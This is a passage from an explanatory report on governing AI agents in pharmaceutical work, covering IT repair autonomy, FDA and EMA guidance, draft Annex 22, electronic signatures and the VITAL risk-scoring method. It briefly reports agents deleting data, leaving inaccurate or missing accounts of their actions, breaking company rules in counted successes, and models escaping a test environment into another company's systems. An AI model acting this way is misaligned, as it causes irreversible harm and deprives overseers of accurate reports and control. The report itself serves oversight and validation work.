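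A setting that only separates reading from writing can't let the agent enlarge a disk without also letting it delete files. The company could instead give the agent a separate account for the laboratory server and approve one change in advance. For instance, it might let the agent add up to 200 GB to that disk once a month, provided the agent records the change and the system's owner reviews it the next day. A person still approves the repair, but during working hours and with time to think about it.

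Backups are still necessary, because permissions don't stop every mistake. Kaya and colleagues used scripts to make typical mistakes in four kinds of database, and could undo every loss of protected rows with the vendors' recommended minimum backups. Restricted accounts stopped agents from dropping whole tables, but most still allowed them to delete individual rows. In at least 20% of the trials where an agent caused damage, it left no usable account of what it had done, so the laboratory should rely on the server's own logs to find out what changed.

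### When an agent should act alone

The main argument for more autonomy is speed. Jha and colleagues cite the CrowdStrike outage of July 2024, which cost large US companies an estimated $5.4 billion. Most faults are much smaller, but staff are slow to respond to them at night. In Incident-Arena, agents took a median of 3.3 minutes to make their first correct change, and an engineer woken by a phone call might take longer than that just to log in.

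The CrowdStrike outage also shows the risk of fast automatic changes. The security software company sent out a faulty update that disabled 8.5 million computers. According to slides for *ITBench*, the fix took 79 minutes and recovery took days. An agent that found the fault in five minutes would have helped some customers, but people would still have had to repair many of the computers by hand.

A simple calculation shows how much a rare bad repair can matter. Suppose a company's on-call engineer takes 40 minutes to restore a service, while an agent that succeeds does it in 10. The agent succeeds in 64% of incidents, achieves nothing in 28% and makes things worse in 8%. The last figure is only an assumption, but it is roughly what Incident-Arena would suggest if every forbidden change did harm. The successes save an average of 19 minutes per incident:

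$$0.64 \times 30 = 19.2 \text{ minutes}$$

If the harmful repairs add an average of four hours each, they cancel out this saving, since 8% of 240 minutes is also 19.2 minutes. The AWS outage lasted 13 hours. This calculation includes only downtime, and on a laboratory server, losing a single controlled record could do more harm than many hours of downtime.

Some repairs are safer to leave to an agent than others. Restarting one of ten identical web servers rarely does much harm. But if all ten are overloaded and the agent mistakes this for a software fault, restarting them one after another pushes more traffic onto the rest and could bring down the whole service. In SREGym's overload problems, two causes kept the service from recovering, and no agent identified both. A limit on how many servers an agent can change in an hour would contain the damage from a wrong diagnosis.

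The ability to undo a failed repair should also help. Stratus achieved the highest repair rate in SREGym, 78.5%, on a system with no unrelated disturbances, and Clark and colleagues credit this ability for the result. With disturbances, Stratus's rate fell to 61.1% using the same model, while Claude Code's stayed at about 76%. An agent that can undo changes therefore still needs a good diagnosis, and it has to notice that a repair has failed before it can undo it.

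For most production systems, the evidence supports letting an agent investigate at any hour and have a proposed fix ready when the engineer logs in. It could act alone on a short list of reversible repairs that the company has tested on that system. If a repair fails, the agent should undo it and call the engineer before trying anything else.

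## What drug regulators require of AI agents

A company can decide for itself which repairs an agent may make on most of its systems, but a validated laboratory server also comes under drug regulation. By December 2026, neither the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) nor the European Medicines Agency (EMA) had issued rules specifically for agents. Existing rules, many of them older than LLMs, apply when an agent's output or actions could affect patients, the quality of a medicine or the evidence that a regulator relies on.

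The table shows which rules apply to an agent at each stage. The European plans come from EMA's *Final Minutes* (2026), which record a June meeting of regulators.

| Work | Rules in force | AI guidance in draft or preparation |
|---|---|---|
| Discovery | Mostly outside GxP | Excluded from the FDA's draft |
| Preclinical safety studies | GLP | FDA draft; EU guidance undecided |
| Clinical trials | GCP | FDA draft; EU guidance on clinical development and on computer systems in trials |
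| Manufacturing | GMP, including Annex 11 on computer systems | FDA draft; EU Annex 22, expected in early 2027 |
| Safety monitoring after approval | Safety-reporting rules | FDA draft; EU questions and answers, with a consultation in spring 2027 |
| Internal IT | GxP rules, if the system supports GxP work | Excluded from the FDA's draft unless it affects patients, drug quality or study results |

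### The FDA's seven-step method

The main American text is the FDA's *Considerations for the Use of Artificial Intelligence to Support Regulatory Decision-Making* (2025), a draft guidance from January of that year. It covers AI that produces information or data to support decisions about a drug's safety, effectiveness or quality. These include the FDA's own decisions and some that companies make under its rules, such as whether a batch meets its specification. The method has seven steps:

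1. Define the question that the model will help answer.
2. Define the context of use: what the model does, how people will use its output and what other evidence they will consider.
3. Assess the risk.
4. Plan how to show that the output is credible.
5. Carry out the plan.
6. Document the results and any departures from the plan.
7. Decide whether the model is adequate for that context of use.

Risk in step 3 combines the model's influence on the decision with the consequences of a wrong decision. The FDA gives two hypothetical examples. Drug A can cause a life-threatening reaction, so in earlier trials every participant stayed under observation for 24 hours after a dose. The sponsor wants to use a model to identify low-risk participants, who would go home instead. The model alone would decide and a mistake could be fatal, so the risk is high. Drug B comes in vials, and a model checks the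 fill level from images. A wrong volume would also be serious, but the manufacturer independently measures a sample from every batch. This check reduces the model's influence, so the risk is medium.

A higher risk requires more evidence. If the evidence falls short at step 7, the sponsor can rely less on the model by adding other evidence, test the model further, add controls, choose a different approach or give up that use.

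The method suits a model that takes an input and returns a prediction, but it is harder to apply to an agent, whose route to an answer can change from run to run. An agent with three reasonable options at each of six steps can take 729 different routes to answer the same question. Testing only the final answers would miss a route that reached the right answer by luck.

Documentation is also a problem. The FDA asks sponsors who use a pre-trained model to specify the data it was trained on. A sponsor whose agent runs on a commercial LLM can't fully do this, because the leading developers don't publish their training data. The FDA asks for such details "as applicable" and in proportion to the risk, so the omission need not rule out a low-risk use, though it probably would rule out using the agent for Drug A.

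One recommendation that fits agents well is that the sponsor should test the person and the AI together if a person will be in the loop. Suppose a model catches 90 of 100 faulty records. A reviewer who reads every record carefully and finds eight of the other ten raises the total to 98, while one who has learned to trust the model and finds only one raises it to 91. Testing the model alone would give 90 in both cases.

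The FDA also expects sponsors to keep monitoring a model for as long as they use it. In manufacturing, companies should put changes to the model through their change control process, and they must report some of those changes to the FDA.

None of this is binding. FDA guidance describes the agency's current thinking, "should" means a recommendation, and this text is still a draft. The FDA drug centre's page, *Artificial Intelligence for Drug Development*, still listed it as a draft in mid-2026, and the FDA has apparently not issued a final version since. Anyone looking for a final version may need to search for "Super Intelligence", because the FDA (2026) has been replacing "artificial intelligence" with that term on its website since an executive order in September.

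The FDA also uses AI itself. *The FDA was all in on AI. Will that change?* (Bilodeau, 2026) describes Elsa, an LLM tool that helps staff write and summarise reports. In December 2025, the agency announced plans to expand its use of agents in reviews of new products, inspections and administration. Marty Makary, the commissioner who promoted this work, has since left, as have the chief AI officer and the acting chief information officer. The acting commissioner, Kyle Diamantas, has said AI remains a top priority, but the departures have made it less clear who directs the agency's AI work. The FDA's use of agents doesn't lower the standard of evidence for a sponsor's agent.

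### What the exclusions leave to company policy

The FDA excludes two kinds of use from the draft. The first is drug discovery, which covers agents such as MAGI and ChatInvent. This exclusion is reasonable because a company has to test a compound in the laboratory and in animals before giving it to people, so a bad prediction usually costs the company money and does patients no harm. But those tests can only catch a bad compound that the agent recommended. If the agent wrongly rejects a good one, no regulator will see it.

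The second exclusion is for operational uses, such as running internal workflows, allocating resources and drafting a submission. It applies only if the use doesn't affect patient safety, drug quality or the reliability of a study's results. An agent that sorts laptop repair requests is clearly excluded. Bayer's PRINCE is harder to classify. Correcting a report's grammar is an operational use, but if PRINCE's search of old safety studies misses one in which animals had seizures, the summary of the drug's safety may be wrong, and the exclusion probably no longer applies. The FDA encourages companies to ask early if they are unsure.

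Because of these exclusions, an agent could delete ten years of discovery data, send an unpublished structure to an outside service or use up the last of a rare compound without departing from the FDA's guidance. Contracts, privacy law and laboratory safety rules cover some of these cases. For the rest, the company has to decide what the agent can access, what it can spend and who approves its actions. The company can borrow from voluntary schemes, such as Singapore's framework for agents, but drug inspectors won't check whether it has.

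Burugupalli, Matos-Filipe and colleagues (2026), in *VITAL*, compared the main American, European and international texts that apply to regulated work, including rules on electronic records, trials and manufacturing. The texts broadly agreed on matching controls to risk, protecting data, controlling changes and keeping audit trails, but none set minimum requirements for limiting an agent's autonomy, governing its tool permissions or reconstructing the steps it took. Most of the team work for AstraZeneca, IQVIA or the chipmaker NVIDIA, and they propose their own method to fill this gap, so they benefit if it looks large. The official texts support their finding, however. The FDA's draft gives detailed advice on training data and performance statistics but none on which tools an agent should be able to call.

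### Annex 22 and the models it would allow

Annex 22 would be the first part of the EU's good manufacturing practice (GMP) guide devoted to AI. EMA's inspectors wrote it with PIC/S, an association of medicines inspectorates from inside and outside the EU. EU law requires manufacturers to follow GMP, and inspectors use the guide to judge whether they do, so a final annex would have more force than an FDA recommendation.

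PIC/S's July 2025 draft of *Annex 22* covers AI in critical applications, meaning those that directly affect patient safety, product quality or data integrity. It allows only models that are both static (they don't learn while in use) and deterministic (they always give the same output for the same input). Manufacturers should therefore not use generative AI or LLMs, which the draft explicitly excludes, in these applications. In non-critical work, they may use an LLM if qualified staff take responsibility for checking that its outputs are suitable.

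Under the draft, therefore, human approval doesn't make an LLM acceptable in critical work, even if a pharmacist checks every answer.

The argument for requiring deterministic models is that their test results are repeatable. If a model rejects a photograph of a cracked vial today, it will reject the same photograph next year. But a deterministic model can also repeat the same mistake every time. And because a camera never takes exactly the same picture twice, the manufacturer also needs to know that small differences in lighting won't change the answer, which determinism doesn't guarantee.

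The draft's definition of "static" is hard to apply to agents. Its glossary defines a static model as one whose parameters are finally set. An agent that keeps notes from earlier sessions can behave differently each month even though nobody has retrained its LLM. Such an agent meets the glossary's definition but arguably not the scope section, which excludes models that adapt their performance by taking in new data. If regulators allow LLMs in critical work, they will need to decide whether an agent's memory counts as part of the model.

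Other requirements would be difficult for an LLM to meet even without the ban:

- The manufacturer should have the documentation on how the model was trained and tested, and review it, even if a supplier did the work.
- Nobody should have used the test data in training. A company can be fairly confident of this for its own unpublished records, but not for anything on the internet.
- Each subgroup in the test data should be large enough for reliable statistics. To be 95% sure that a model gets fewer than 1% of cases wrong in one subgroup, a manufacturer needs about 300 test cases from it without a single mistake.
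- The model should perform at least as well as the process it replaces, so the company has to measure how well its staff do the job now.

### What the draft asks of human review

Under the PIC/S draft, a manufacturer that tests a model less because a person makes the final decision should describe that person's responsibility and monitor their training and consistency, as it would for any manual process. It should also keep records of the reviews. Depending on the risk and the amount of testing, the person may have to check every output. This is stricter than the approach of many companies, which treat human review as a safeguard that needs no testing of its own.

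Checking every output of an AI tool may not be enough. In Pharmaceutical Online's *What Europe's Draft Annex 22 Actually Asks Of Human Oversight Of AI*, compliance consultant Sachin Bhandari describes a client whose AI tool rated the seriousness of manufacturing faults. Quality staff approved each rating, and each one looked reasonable. A periodic review then showed that the tool had never rated a fault at one site as high risk. The tool had learned from a factory that made sterile products, while this site did packaging. When it didn't find familiar words such as "sterile", it rated faults as low or medium risk, including some that should have been high.

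The reviewers saw one rating at a time, but the error was visible only across several months of ratings. The company now requires a formal change and an assessment before anyone uses the tool at a site it was not trained on. Following the draft's testing rules might have caught the problem earlier, because they give geographical site as an example of a subgroup that a manufacturer should test separately. The case suggests that someone should regularly review the pattern of an agent's decisions as well as approve each one.

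### Industry's objections and the regulators' response

Manufacturers objected mainly to the exclusion of whole technologies. ISPE, an association of pharmaceutical engineers, asked regulators to allow dynamic, probabilistic and generative models in critical work if a company evaluates them rigorously and justifies their use based on risk. It argued that limiting the annex to static models would restrict innovation. According to GMP Publishing, a specialist publisher, one of the main themes of the consultation was that regulators should judge each use by its purpose and importance to GMP instead of prohibiting LLMs outright.

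The objection is strongest where something else verifies the output. If a validated calculation confirms the value an LLM proposes, banning the LLM adds little protection. The objection is weaker where the only check is a company's judgement that the risk is low, since the company also wants to use the tool.

EMA has not rejected the objection. The consultation drew about 1,300 comments, and in February 2026 EMA (2026) told industry that it was revising the text and expected to publish it by the end of the year. It then held a workshop on 30 June and 1 July. GMP Publishing's *Annex 22* reports that the agency was reassessing the exclusion of generative AI and wanted evidence on guardrails, which are separate controls that block unacceptable outputs, and other ways to manage the risk. EMA is right to ask for this evidence, but a guardrail that only checks whether a fault has one of three permitted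 ratings would have passed every mistake at the packaging site.

No final text had appeared by early November, and EMA's June minutes put publication in early 2027, so any changes from the draft are still unknown. A manufacturer planning a system now would be unwise to count on regulators lifting the ban, but it could design the system so that an LLM could do more of the work later.

Regulators are also asking industry about human review in other areas. In early results from a survey on using AI to monitor drug safety after approval, regulators and companies considered human oversight the most important topic for the coming guidance.

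### Electronic records and signatures

Two older sets of rules already apply to agents in regulated work. In the United States, 21 CFR Part 11 (Part 11 of Title 21 of the Code of Federal Regulations) sets the conditions under which the FDA accepts electronic records and signatures in place of paper. Companies must validate the systems that hold these records, limit access to authorised people and keep an audit trail of entries, changes and deletions. An electronic signature must belong to one individual, and the signed record must show the signer's name, the time and the meaning of the signature, such as review or approval.

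The European equivalent for manufacturing is Annex 11, which regulators last revised substantially in 2011, according to European Pharmaceutical Review. It requires companies to control changes to computer systems through a defined procedure and to link each electronic signature permanently to its record. Regulators consulted on a new version alongside Annex 22. They also proposed changes to the chapter on documentation, which would clarify the requirements for electronic records and signatures, according to GMP Publishing's *EU GMP Guide*.

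These rules assume that a person is behind each action, which is a problem when an agent uses a person's account. If a repair agent runs under an engineer's login, as Kiro reportedly ran with its operator's permissions, the audit trail will falsely show that the engineer made the change, even if the change itself was correct. An agent in regulated work should therefore have its own account, clearly labelled as an agent's, and the log should also name the person who started or approved the task.

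### The joint principles and the EU AI Act

In January 2026, the FDA and EMA jointly published ten short, general principles for good AI practice in drug development. Burugupalli and colleagues find that the principles support defining the context of use, governing data, monitoring systems in use and controlling changes, but contain no detailed requirements for agents. The principles are mainly useful because a company working in both the US and the EU can build one set of procedures. The agencies are also writing a joint glossary of about 50 AI terms, which could help because GMP inspectors and machine-learning engineers use "validation" to mean different things.

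The EU's AI Act is binding law, but it has limited effect on drug research because Article 2 exempts AI systems and models developed and put into service solely for scientific research and development. An agent built only to design molecules has a good claim to this exemption. The LLM inside it probably doesn't, since its developer sells it for many other purposes. The agent may also lose the exemption if the company uses it to run a factory as well.

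The Act's human-oversight rule, Article 14, applies only to high-risk systems. It requires providers to design these systems so that people can understand their limits, avoid over-trusting them, override their outputs and stop them. Two annexes set out the high-risk categories. Annex III lists uses such as recruitment and credit scoring, and Annex I covers AI in products already subject to EU safety laws, including medical devices. Neither annex names drug discovery or making medicines. An agent that screens a drug company's job applicants would therefore face stricter oversight rules under the Act than one that repairs its laboratory server.

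The EU has also postponed these rules. IntuitionLabs, citing the European Commission, gives the latest dates as 2 December 2027 for the Annex III uses (originally August 2026) and 2 August 2028 for AI in Annex I products (originally August 2027). Most of the Act's other rules have applied since 2 August 2026.

Another proposal, the European Biotech Act, would require EMA to develop AI guidance for every stage from preclinical research to safety monitoring. The Commission proposed it in December 2025, and the European Parliament and member states were still negotiating it in June.

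### An agent that changes a validated system

The laboratory server is a useful test of these rules. Its disk is filling up, and an agent proposes adding 200 GB of storage.

The change has to follow a procedure, whether a person or an AI agent makes it, and Annex 11 makes no exception for small or urgent changes. But the procedure doesn't have to require a meeting for every repair, so the limited advance permission described earlier can satisfy the rule.

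Companies and inspectors could reasonably disagree about whether an LLM may decide when to use that permission. On a strict reading of draft Annex 22, the agent should not use an LLM, because it can alter a server that holds the results used to decide whether a batch is good, and so has a direct impact on data integrity. On a looser reading, the annex is about models that predict or classify manufacturing data, and adding disk space is ordinary IT maintenance. The looser reading is harder to defend if the agent can also delete files.

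A company can avoid the argument in this case by having an ordinary script extend the disk when it is 95% full, while the LLM investigates the cause and drafts an explanation for the system's owner. Because the script is deterministic, engineers can validate it in the usual way. This wouldn't work for unforeseen faults, where an agent is most useful, so a person would have to approve those repairs.

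A new LLM could also lead the agent to choose different repairs even if nobody has changed the server, so the company should lock the LLM version it uses and put upgrades to it through change control too.

### An early research result that enters a submission

In another case, a discovery agent predicts that a compound won't damage the liver, and the company continues developing it. Three years later, the sponsor applies to start a trial in people.

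If the application relies on laboratory and animal studies of the liver, the prediction is only part of the compound's history, so the FDA's draft doesn't cover it and the sponsor doesn't need to defend it. If the sponsor instead cites the prediction as a reason to run fewer animal studies, it supports a decision about safety. The FDA lists this use among its examples, so the seven steps apply.

EMA takes a similar position. Its 2024 reflection paper on AI treats discovery as low risk, but advises companies to follow the principles for preclinical development if the results become part of the evidence for review. Neither agency specifies how early in the research process this applies, for example whether it covers an agent that chooses which published studies a toxicologist reads before writing the safety assessment. Europe may not clarify this soon, because in June EMA's steering group had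 yet to establish whether there would be separate AI guidance for preclinical work.

The same uncertainty affects a proposal from pathologists who examine animal tissue for signs of toxicity. In *Potential Role of Agentic Artificial Intelligence in Toxicologic Pathology*, Rajpoot, Haworth and colleagues (2026) suggest trying agents first in studies outside GLP, where the agents could draft reports while the pathologist remains responsible for the final version. The paper came out of a discussion that included several large drug companies and was hosted by Histofy, which develops AI for pathology. Starting outside GLP is sensible, but their suggestions include dose-range finding, in which researchers look for suitable doses for the main safety studies. A mistake there could carry over into a GLP study, and sponsors often include the dose-range results in their applications.

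A company can't create the evidence afterwards. By the time the sponsor wants to cite the liver prediction, the supplier may have withdrawn the model and the logs may be gone. It is much easier to save the model version, input data and trajectory for every compound that moves into preclinical testing than to work out which compounds will matter.

### A record that needs a signature

An agent can also fill in a batch record, the document that shows how a factory made one batch of a medicine. It copies in the weights and temperatures, finds them all within limits and reaches the space for the supervisor's signature.

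Under Part 11, an agent can't sign, because an electronic signature belongs to one person and only that person may use it. A supervisor who gives the agent their password breaks this rule, as does a company that issues the agent its own signature. A browser agent could accidentally sign as the supervisor if the supervisor is logged in and the browser has saved the password. The signing step should therefore require something the agent can't supply, such as a fingerprint or a code from a separate device. In the EU, only a legally designated expert called a Qualified Person can certify a batch for release, so a company can't delegate that decision to software.

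The agent may also prepare the record, if the company has validated that use and the audit trail shows which entries came from the agent. American manufacturing rules already let automated equipment replace one of the two people who would otherwise perform and check certain steps, as long as a person checks that the equipment worked properly. Whether an LLM agent could qualify as such equipment is untested, and draft Annex 22 would count against it for critical steps.

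The rules are least clear about how much the supervisor must do before signing. Part 11 requires the record to state what the signature means, but doesn't specify how long the review should take or what evidence the signer should see. If the agent prepares 200 records and the supervisor signs them all in ten minutes, the supervisor has spent an average of three seconds on each. Every signature is technically valid, but an inspector could fairly ask what the supervisor reviewed. The company could have the software show the original instrument readings beside the agent's entries, and occasionally insert a known error in a training copy to see whether reviewers find it. These tests would also produce the evidence of consistent performance that draft Annex 22 calls for.

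### Why the sponsor stays responsible

The official texts leave little doubt that companies remain responsible when they use AI agents. The FDA states that sponsors must comply with the law "regardless of the technology utilized", so a company can't defend a missed safety report by showing that an agent failed to send it. The FDA also states that a manufacturer's quality unit is ultimately responsible for the quality of the finished drug.

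Responsibility stays with the sponsor partly for practical reasons. The sponsor chose the agent, set its permissions and can stop the trial. It can compensate a patient or recall a product, and a regulator can inspect it, fine it or refuse its application. None of that is possible with an agent. If responsibility moved to the software, a company could reduce its legal risk by giving dangerous decisions to a system it did not understand well.

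US rules let a sponsor transfer specific trial duties in writing to a contract research organisation, which then answers to the FDA for them. A supplier that only sells access to an LLM has not taken on such duties. Its contract may entitle the sponsor to compensation after a failure, but the sponsor must still answer to the regulator.

Sponsors can fairly object that this makes them answer for things they can't inspect, such as an LLM's training data or a supplier's unannounced update. Better access to suppliers' test results would help, and a large company can negotiate for it. If the supplier refuses, the sponsor can reduce the agent's influence, as the manufacturer of Drug B did by measuring a sample from every batch. If no independent check is possible, the sponsor should leave the decision to a person.

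## VITAL: a method for deciding how much evidence an agent needs

Regulators expect a company to match its evidence for an AI system to the system's risk, but they have not explained how to do this for an agent. In November 2026, Burugupalli and colleagues from AstraZeneca, NVIDIA, IQVIA and the University of California, Irvine, proposed a method called VITAL, which stands for Validation by Intended use, Traceability, Autonomy and Lifecycle evidence. A company gives its agent a risk score, which determines how much testing, documentation and monitoring the agent needs. The researchers designed VITAL for planning and running clinical trials, but also suggest how a company could adapt it to other work.

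VITAL is based on 113 publications, existing regulations and interviews with 18 experts. Few of the publications covered the problems most specific to agents. While 98 covered changes in a model over time, only 14 covered security and the misuse of tools, and five covered limits on autonomy and the points where a person must approve an action. The interviews, which lasted 30 to 45 minutes, helped fill this gap. The interviewees worked in drug development, clinical research services and AI computing, and confidentiality agreements keep the transcripts private. These sources are a reasonable basis for designing a method, but they can't show that it works.

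### Checking the steps as well as the answer

VITAL's central claim is that a company must validate an agent's trajectory as well as its output. For example, an agent might rank hospitals and clinics as possible trial sites. One part of the agent may read the trial protocol correctly and another may find the right figures for past recruitment. But if information about the sites' current capacity gets lost between the two, the ranking will be misleading, and a reviewer who sees only the ranking may not notice.

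*trajectory-judge* (Mohammadi, 2026) tested a similar problem at a simulated customer-support desk by planting single faults in correct runs. In one, the agent paid the right refund without checking that the customer was eligible. Four of the six kinds of fault left the agent's final reply unchanged. A language model that saw only the request and the reply flagged 34% to 76% of the runs with these faults, depending on the kind of fault. It flagged the matching correct runs just as often, so it was not detecting the faults. When the same model saw every step and was told to check each one, it flagged all 200 runs with these faults and none of the 100 correct runs.

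Checking each step was not enough either, because it caught only nine of 50 faults in which the agent added an invented promise to its reply. A smaller model was useless as a checker because it flagged every correct run.

Agents also make such mistakes without anyone planting them. In *Beyond Task Completion*, Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026) re-examined customer-service tasks that a benchmark had counted as successes for GPT-5 and two other models, and found that 27% to 78% of the successes included a violation, such as breaking a company rule or misstating it to the customer. GPT-5 also judged the runs, so some of the violations may be false alarms. Neither study covers drug research, but a clinical-trial agent could also reach a correct answer in an unacceptable way, for example by opening patient records without permission.

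A trajectory is better evidence of what an agent did than of why it did it. VITAL calls for records that let an independent reviewer understand why each action occurred, which may be too much to expect. As the PocketOS deletion showed, a model can give a plausible explanation that doesn't match what led to its action. *GroundEval* (2026), another method for testing agents, avoids this problem by checking observable actions instead of the model's private reasoning.

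### The four layers

VITAL has four layers:

1. **Frame the context and risk.** The company writes down who will use the agent and for what, which data it may use, what it must never do and when it must hand over to a person. It then scores the risk.
2. **Establish controls.** The eight requirements cover matters such as data quality, suppliers and change control. They include least-privilege access, a register of approved sources and logs that allow someone to reconstruct each run.
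3. **Validate behaviour.** The company tests how the agent plans, uses tools, retrieves information, passes work between its parts and interacts with people.
4. **Document the evidence.** Ten kinds of record cover everything from the context of use to the plan for monitoring the agent once it is in service.

The initial score ignores human review and other safeguards. The company adds those in the second layer and can then assess the remaining risk. This prevents a company from calling a dangerous agent low-risk just because someone approves its actions. The approval also needs testing. Burugupalli and colleagues consider it effective only if the reviewer has enough information, authority and time to prevent harm.

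The score should also reflect the agent's effective autonomy, including what it could do with any credential it might plausibly reach. This principle is right, but assessors can apply it only to credentials they know about. An assessor at PocketOS would probably have missed the token and scored the agent too low.

In July 2026, OpenAI's models escaped a test environment and broke into another company's systems. Burugupalli and colleagues cite this incident as a reason to assume that any containment can fail. Under VITAL, a company therefore validates the test environment, network routes and credentials as part of the system.

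A company can reuse test results from elsewhere only if they support the specific claim it wants to make, they come from a similar use and configuration, and nothing important has changed since the test. For example, a model's benchmark score for diagnosing IT faults would not show that a company's repair agent is safe, because the agent has different tools and permissions.

The company also records why it approved the agent, including any failed tests or dissent, and what would require it to reconsider. Suppose it approves a site-ranking agent on condition that the recruitment data is less than three months old. If the data supplier falls six months behind, the company has to reconsider the approval, even though nobody has changed the agent.

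### The ladder and the formula

The score starts from a ten-level ladder.

| Level | What the agent does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Retrieves information | Searches the text of a protocol |
| 2 | Summarises | Extracts a schedule of patient visits |
| 3 | Points out patterns | Shows that a trial demands many procedures |
| 4 | Applies fixed rules | Scores the burden on patients with a set formula |
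| 5 | Recommends | Ranks possible measures of a drug's effect |
| 6 | Recommends using changing context | Ranks sites by staffing, location and competing trials |
| 7 | Carries out approved actions | Sends follow-up messages to sites |
| 8 | Plans and acts to reach a goal | Works through open problems from an inspection |
| 9 | Balances competing goals | Trades recruitment speed against quality |
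| 10 | Changes its own behaviour over time | Updates its scoring rules as it learns |

An agent between two levels can get a half-step, such as 5.5. The company then multiplies the level, $A$, by three factors to get the risk score, $R$:

$$R = A \times M_{\text{reversibility}} \times M_{\text{transparency}} \times M_{\text{patient}}$$

| Factor | 1.0 | 1.25 | 1.5 | 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reversibility | Easy to reverse | Partly reversible | Difficult to reverse | Not used |
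| Transparency | Transparent | Partly explainable | Hard to explain or challenge | Not used |
| Patient impact | None plausible | Indirect | Affects who can join a trial | Direct care or a safety-critical action |

A score below 5 is Low, 5 to just under 10 is Moderate, 10 to just under 20 is High, 20 to just under 35 is Very High, and above 35 is Critical.

Three floor rules can raise the category. An agent that affects patients' eligibility is at least High. One involved in direct care or a safety-critical action is at least Very High, and it is Critical if it is also at level 7 or above. For example, a tool that only looks up doses for nurses who treat trial participants is at level 1. Even with a patient factor of 3, it might score 3, which is Low. But a wrong dose could kill someone, so the second rule raises the tool to Very High.

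### Two trial agents and the evidence they need

AstraZeneca has built a site-selection agent that reads a protocol, gathers data on possible sites, ranks them and compares combinations of countries. Staff make the final choice. Burugupalli and colleagues put it at level 5.5 because it combines many signals but takes no action itself. People can easily reject a ranking, so reversibility is 1.0. Transparency is 1.25 because the evidence is varied and the ranking can be hard to challenge. They see no plausible effect on patients, which gives a factor of 1.0:

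$$5.5 \times 1.0 \times 1.25 \times 1.0 \approx 6.9 \quad \text{(Moderate)}$$

The patient factor looks too low, because the choice of sites affects which patients can reach the trial. Burugupalli and colleagues count similar effects as indirect patient impact for an agent that suggests ways to rescue slow-recruiting trials. But a patient factor of 1.25 would raise the site-selection score only to 8.6, which is in the same category.

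Their trial-design agent is a hypothetical system that compares possible designs on statistical strength, cost, duration and the burden on participants. It can't change the protocol, and people approve its assumptions and the final design. Even so, it is at level 9 because it balances competing goals. All three factors are 1.5, since a design becomes harder to undo as work proceeds, the recommendation depends on many assumptions, and the design may affect who can take part:

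$$9 \times 1.5 \times 1.5 \times 1.5 \approx 30.4 \quad \text{(Very High)}$$

VITAL's decision tree links each of the five categories to a minimum set of evidence, and the worked examples show how these requirements grow. The High example is another AstraZeneca agent, which analyses how common a disease is and how doctors treat it.

| Category and agent | Tests | Records |
|---|---|---|
| Moderate: site selection | Varied protocols, missing or conflicting data, comparison with past choices, expert review | Sources, ranking rules, test results and a trace of each ranking |
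| High: disease analysis | Repeated runs, reproduction of the results, expert review, attempts to mislead the agent or escape its sandbox | Analysis code, execution logs and limits on numerical error set before testing |
| Very High: trial design | Independent checks of the calculation tools, changed assumptions, forbidden designs, effects on different groups of patients | Every version of the assumptions and weights, full trajectories and independent clinical and statistical reviews |

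All three agents also need a monitoring plan and rules for when to test them again. Some of the differences between their requirements reflect the work they do more than the risk they pose. For example, the trial-design tests check whether the agent presents one design as the best when a small change in the weights would favour another. The shortest trial might rank first if speed counts for 60% of the score, but not if it counts for 50%. A company would want that test even if its agent were rated Moderate.

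None of the four worked examples was rated Low or Critical. The category determines how thorough the work must be, so a Low tool that only searches protocols should need a short specification and simple tests, while a Critical agent would need the strongest controls and closest monitoring.

### Scoring an IT repair agent

Burugupalli and colleagues suggest that, outside clinical work, a company could replace the patient factor with a domain-consequence factor, which measures harm to other regulated or business-critical activities. They give financial reporting as an example but don't score an IT agent, so the scores below are an illustration, and all the values are assumptions.

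Consider a repair agent on the laboratory server whose disk was filling up. It investigates faults and makes repairs without asking, which puts it at level 8. Its account can delete files, including some with no separate backup, so reversibility is 1.5. The logs show each command but don't fully explain the diagnosis, so transparency is 1.25. Losing a test result could delay a batch of medicine or weaken the evidence for releasing it, which is an indirect consequence and gives 1.25:

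$$8 \times 1.5 \times 1.25 \times 1.25 = 18.75 \quad \text{(High)}$$

For this agent, the equivalent of the High tests would be to replay past incidents many times, including some with misleading or missing data, and check that the agent can't delete a controlled record even if a file contains an instruction to do so. The company should also check that an engineer can stop the agent during a repair, and repeat the tests when the supplier changes the model.

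If an assessor judged the consequence to be 1.5, the score would be 22.5, or Very High. Permissions make a bigger difference. A read-only version that diagnoses the fault and recommends a repair would be at level 6 with a reversibility of 1.0, and would score 9.4, or Moderate. But if that agent could borrow an administrator's permissions during an incident, as Azure's agent can, a careful assessor would have to consider those permissions too.

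Replacing the patient factor also removes the floor rules that depend on it. That would be a mistake for a laboratory server, because its records help keep bad medicine from patients. The company could score both kinds of consequence and use the higher score. It could also add its own floor rule, such as rating any agent that can destroy a controlled record as at least High.

### How reliable the score is

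The multipliers are illustrative, and Burugupalli and colleagues did not derive them from data. To see how much the values matter, they recalculated the four examples with wider and narrower multipliers. In the narrower set, for instance, 1.25 became 1.1 and 1.5 became 1.25.

| Agent | Original | Wider | Narrower |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disease analysis | 10.0, High | 10.8, High | 8.8, Moderate |
| Site selection | 6.9, Moderate | 7.4, Moderate | 6.1, Moderate |
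| Recruitment rescue | 11.7, High | 14.8, High | 8.0, Moderate |
| Trial design | 30.4, Very High | 33.5, Very High | 17.6, High |

Three of the four agents changed category with the narrower multipliers. This slightly exaggerates the problem, because every score fell while the thresholds stayed the same, and a company that chose smaller multipliers could also lower its thresholds. But new thresholds can't undo the change in order between the two middle agents. Recruitment rescue scored higher than disease analysis with the original multipliers and lower with the narrower ones.

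Burugupalli and colleagues reply that site selection always scored lowest and trial design highest, and that each company should set the multipliers and thresholds to suit its work and risk tolerance. This is sensible, but it lets a company choose values that allow it to avoid expensive tests. The company should therefore set the values before it scores any agents, and have its quality department approve later changes.

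An agent's level on the ladder can affect its score as much as the multipliers do. The disease-analysis agent is at level 8 because it plans and carries out an analysis. The site-selection agent also coordinates several steps, but it is at 5.5 because it takes no action outside the analysis, although the disease-analysis agent takes none either. At level 6 the disease-analysis agent would score 7.5, or Moderate, and at level 8 the site-selection agent would score 10, or High. Reasonable assessors could choose either level for each agent.

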